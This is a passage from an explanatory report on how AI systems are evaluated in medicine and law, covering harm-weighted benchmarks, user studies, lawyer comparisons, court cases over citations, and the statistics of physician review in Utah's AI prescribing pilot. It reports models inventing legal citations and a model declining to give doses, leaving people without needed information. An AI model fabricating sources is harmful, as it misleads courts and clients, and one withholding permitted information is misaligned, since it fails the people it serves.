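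### Grading advice by the harm it could do

In real consultations, the question is often what to do next, and a bad answer may harm the patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. They rewrote 100 cases in ten specialties so that nobody could identify the patients, and made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. They have since updated the results with models from 2026.

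In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly and with protective medication.

For each case, three physicians independently rated possible actions, 4,249 in all, from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. Ratings further from 5 meant greater potential harm, and Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did.

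They then weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for three actions, one at each level, and a model recommends the mild and the moderate one but misses the severe one. It has covered two actions out of three, but only 9/33 of the weight, or 27 per cent. If everything it did recommend was appropriate, its precision is 100 per cent. The study's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

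F1 = 2 × (1.00 × 0.27) / (1.00 + 0.27) = 0.43

So one serious omission more than halves the score of an answer that contains nothing wrong. This scoring is much closer to the expected loss than a rubric with weights from 1 to 5, but 24 to 1 is still a narrow range when the harms run from minor discomfort to death.

Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did best as a group. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctor received no advice and did nothing, there would be potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. The rate for the worst model was about a third lower than this, and the rate for the best system was more than nine tenths lower.

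The low figure is less certain than if the benchmark's 1,100 tasks were independent, because results on variants of the same case have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. The 11 versions of each of 100 cases carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases, by the formula for effective sample size used for the tax firm. With 150 independent cases, an observed rate of 2.9 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 7 per cent.

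The rates also depend on how strictly answers are graded. The model grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the figures as indicators for these cases, not as rates of harm in clinics. The grader seems sound, since it agreed with physicians about as closely (a kappa of 0.80) as they agreed with one another (0.78).

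Omissions were also the larger problem in *IatroBench* (2026), which scored six models separately for harmful statements and harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful statements, the lowest figure reported, but 1.13 for harmful omissions. A model that declines to give a dose avoids giving a wrong one, but may leave the person who asked without information they need. Claude Opus had the lowest score for omissions, 0.79, and the next models scored about 0.85. Opus also did the grading, so its lead is weak evidence that it omits less.

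Carrying out medical advice is harder for models than giving it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested 12 AI agents on 100 tasks drawn from real consultations. The agents had to find information, place orders and write notes in an electronic health record. The best agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks, and only 28 per cent reliably over repeated attempts, so a doctor who delegated these tasks in May 2026 would have had to check the agents' work on every one.

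### Members of the public with a chatbot

These studies all score what a model writes, but patients benefit only if they tell the model the right things and act sensibly on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Andrew Bean, who led the study at Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of its kind (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

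Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the right course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which mostly meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

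The models did well on their own at naming conditions, and less well at choosing what to do:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the model users had succeeded, those odds would imply a success rate of about 47 per cent in the control group. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do. Overall, 43 per cent of responses were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

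The table shows that part of the loss occurred when participants described the scenario to the model. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 66 per cent when it relied on what a participant told it. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16. More symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. The rest of the loss occurred after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

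The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Comparing outputs can't show how well a model works with people. When a model outscores a physician on a written case, it hasn't had to get the story out of the patient or make sure the patient understands what to do, which are both part of the physician's job. Neither exam questions on the same topics nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well each model would do with people. Simulated patients are themselves language models and presumably describe their symptoms more completely than a worried person does.

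Participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have skipped details that someone in real pain would mention. The models are also two generations old or more. OpenAI reports that older models and physicians both fail to ask for missing context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant does, so the newer model should help with the first part of the loss. But OpenAI's panel judged written replies and didn't follow what anyone did after reading them, so whether the public would now do better is unknown.

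A repeat of the Oxford trial would also be harder to run. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of what people can do with AI. The researchers described difficulties with models that change during a study, participants whose skill with AI varies, and control groups that can easily use AI too. A control group that uses a search engine today will often see an AI answer at the top of the page.

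### Physicians with a chatbot

Wu and colleagues ran the closest thing to an update, a randomised trial with a much newer model and with doctors instead of patients. Each of the 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window and two with any resource they liked.

The physicians' plans scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. An earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite found much the same for diagnosis. When physicians in the new trial used the assistant, they sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

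If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either set alone. Some of the physicians' omissions may have been deliberate, since a busy doctor might not consider routine counselling worth writing down. But the score also penalises inappropriate actions, so longer lists alone don't explain the improvement. The physicians and the model missed different things, as one would want from a second opinion.

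In the study, GPT-5.4 and similar models scored higher than generalist physicians on these cases. The study doesn't show how the models compare with specialists, who wrote the answer key but didn't take the test. The comparison with physicians also uses the combined score, so it doesn't show whether the best models make severe errors as rarely as physicians do. That would require the physicians' severe-error rate, to compare with the models' 2.9 to 24.6 per cent.

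### Lawyers as the baseline

Legal comparisons have been smaller, and the best-known ones are more than a year old. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests models, published the *Vals Legal AI Report*, which compared four legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks. The best product scored about 95 per cent at answering questions about documents, compared with about 70 for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at redlining, or marking up changes to a contract (about 80 to 65), and at research in American company filings (about 70 to 55).

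A follow-up in October 2025 covered legal research. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74 and 78 per cent on about 200 questions, and the lawyers scored 69. Leads of five to nine points warrant some caution because lawyers' rubric scores in JudgmentBench hardly separated good legal work from better work. But the products clearly met the standard of an ordinary lawyer on questions that come with everything needed to answer them.

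*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a tool that retrieves legal sources), or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview. These results are more positive than those of the Oxford study, perhaps because law students know which facts matter and can recognise a poor answer. The students using o1-preview also produced some invented material, whereas those using Vincent AI produced about as much as those without AI.

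### Invented citations

Practising lawyers have made the same mistake with real clients. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material made up by AI. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since.

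The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings, 500 cases would be a rate of 0.5 per cent, but if there were five million, the rate would be 0.01 per cent. The database also includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. If those are one in five, the true number is five times as high. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so even a reliable rate wouldn't show how often lawyers make these errors.

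For the same reasons, a rising count doesn't show that models are getting worse. The count could rise even while each new model invented fewer citations, if more people used AI or if judges and opposing lawyers checked citations more often. To estimate a rate, researchers could draw a random sample of filings, check every citation and find out which filings were written with AI. The filings written without AI would provide a human baseline, since lawyers also miscite cases on their own.

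The court cases are better evidence about how people review model output than about the models themselves. A lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a decision exists, and has a professional duty to do so. Since lawyers sometimes skip even this check, it would be unwise to assume that a reviewer will catch subtler errors, such as a real case that doesn't support the argument.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

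Utah is testing a system that reduces physician review as an AI treats more patients. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the rules described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

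This amounts to calibrating the model while it works. How much the physician can learn depends on the true error rate. The figures below give the chance of seeing at least one error, assuming that errors are independent and that the physician recognises every one:

| True error rate | In 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
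| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, Utah can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 without an error, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. So the early stages would almost certainly expose a system that often prescribes the wrong treatment, but they would probably miss a serious error that affects one patient in 1,000. A system used across a state could make that error many times.

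The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing if the system gets worse. Suppose the physician checks 20 of 1,000 prescriptions each week, and a software update raises the error rate to 1 per cent. The chance of finding an error in any one week is about 18 per cent, so the physician would find the first one after five or six weeks on average. By then, more than 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, finding the first error would take almost a year on average.

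A random sample is also a slow way to learn about unusual patients. For example, doctors generally avoid some acne creams in pregnancy. If 1 per cent of patients were pregnant, a physician who checked 20 random prescriptions a week would see only about ten for pregnant patients in a year. Checking every prescription for such patients, and fewer of the rest, would reveal more for the same effort.

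Utah also limits the possible harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of topical treatments. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A rare error that 500 reviews would miss is easier to accept when the likely result is irritated skin. The same review schedule would be much too short for a system that prescribed blood thinners.

None of these checks shows whether the AI prescribes as well as a doctor, because the physician reviews only the AI's decisions. Nolla could compare them by adding some doctors' acne prescriptions, unlabeled, to the weekly sample and having the physician judge them all by the same standard.
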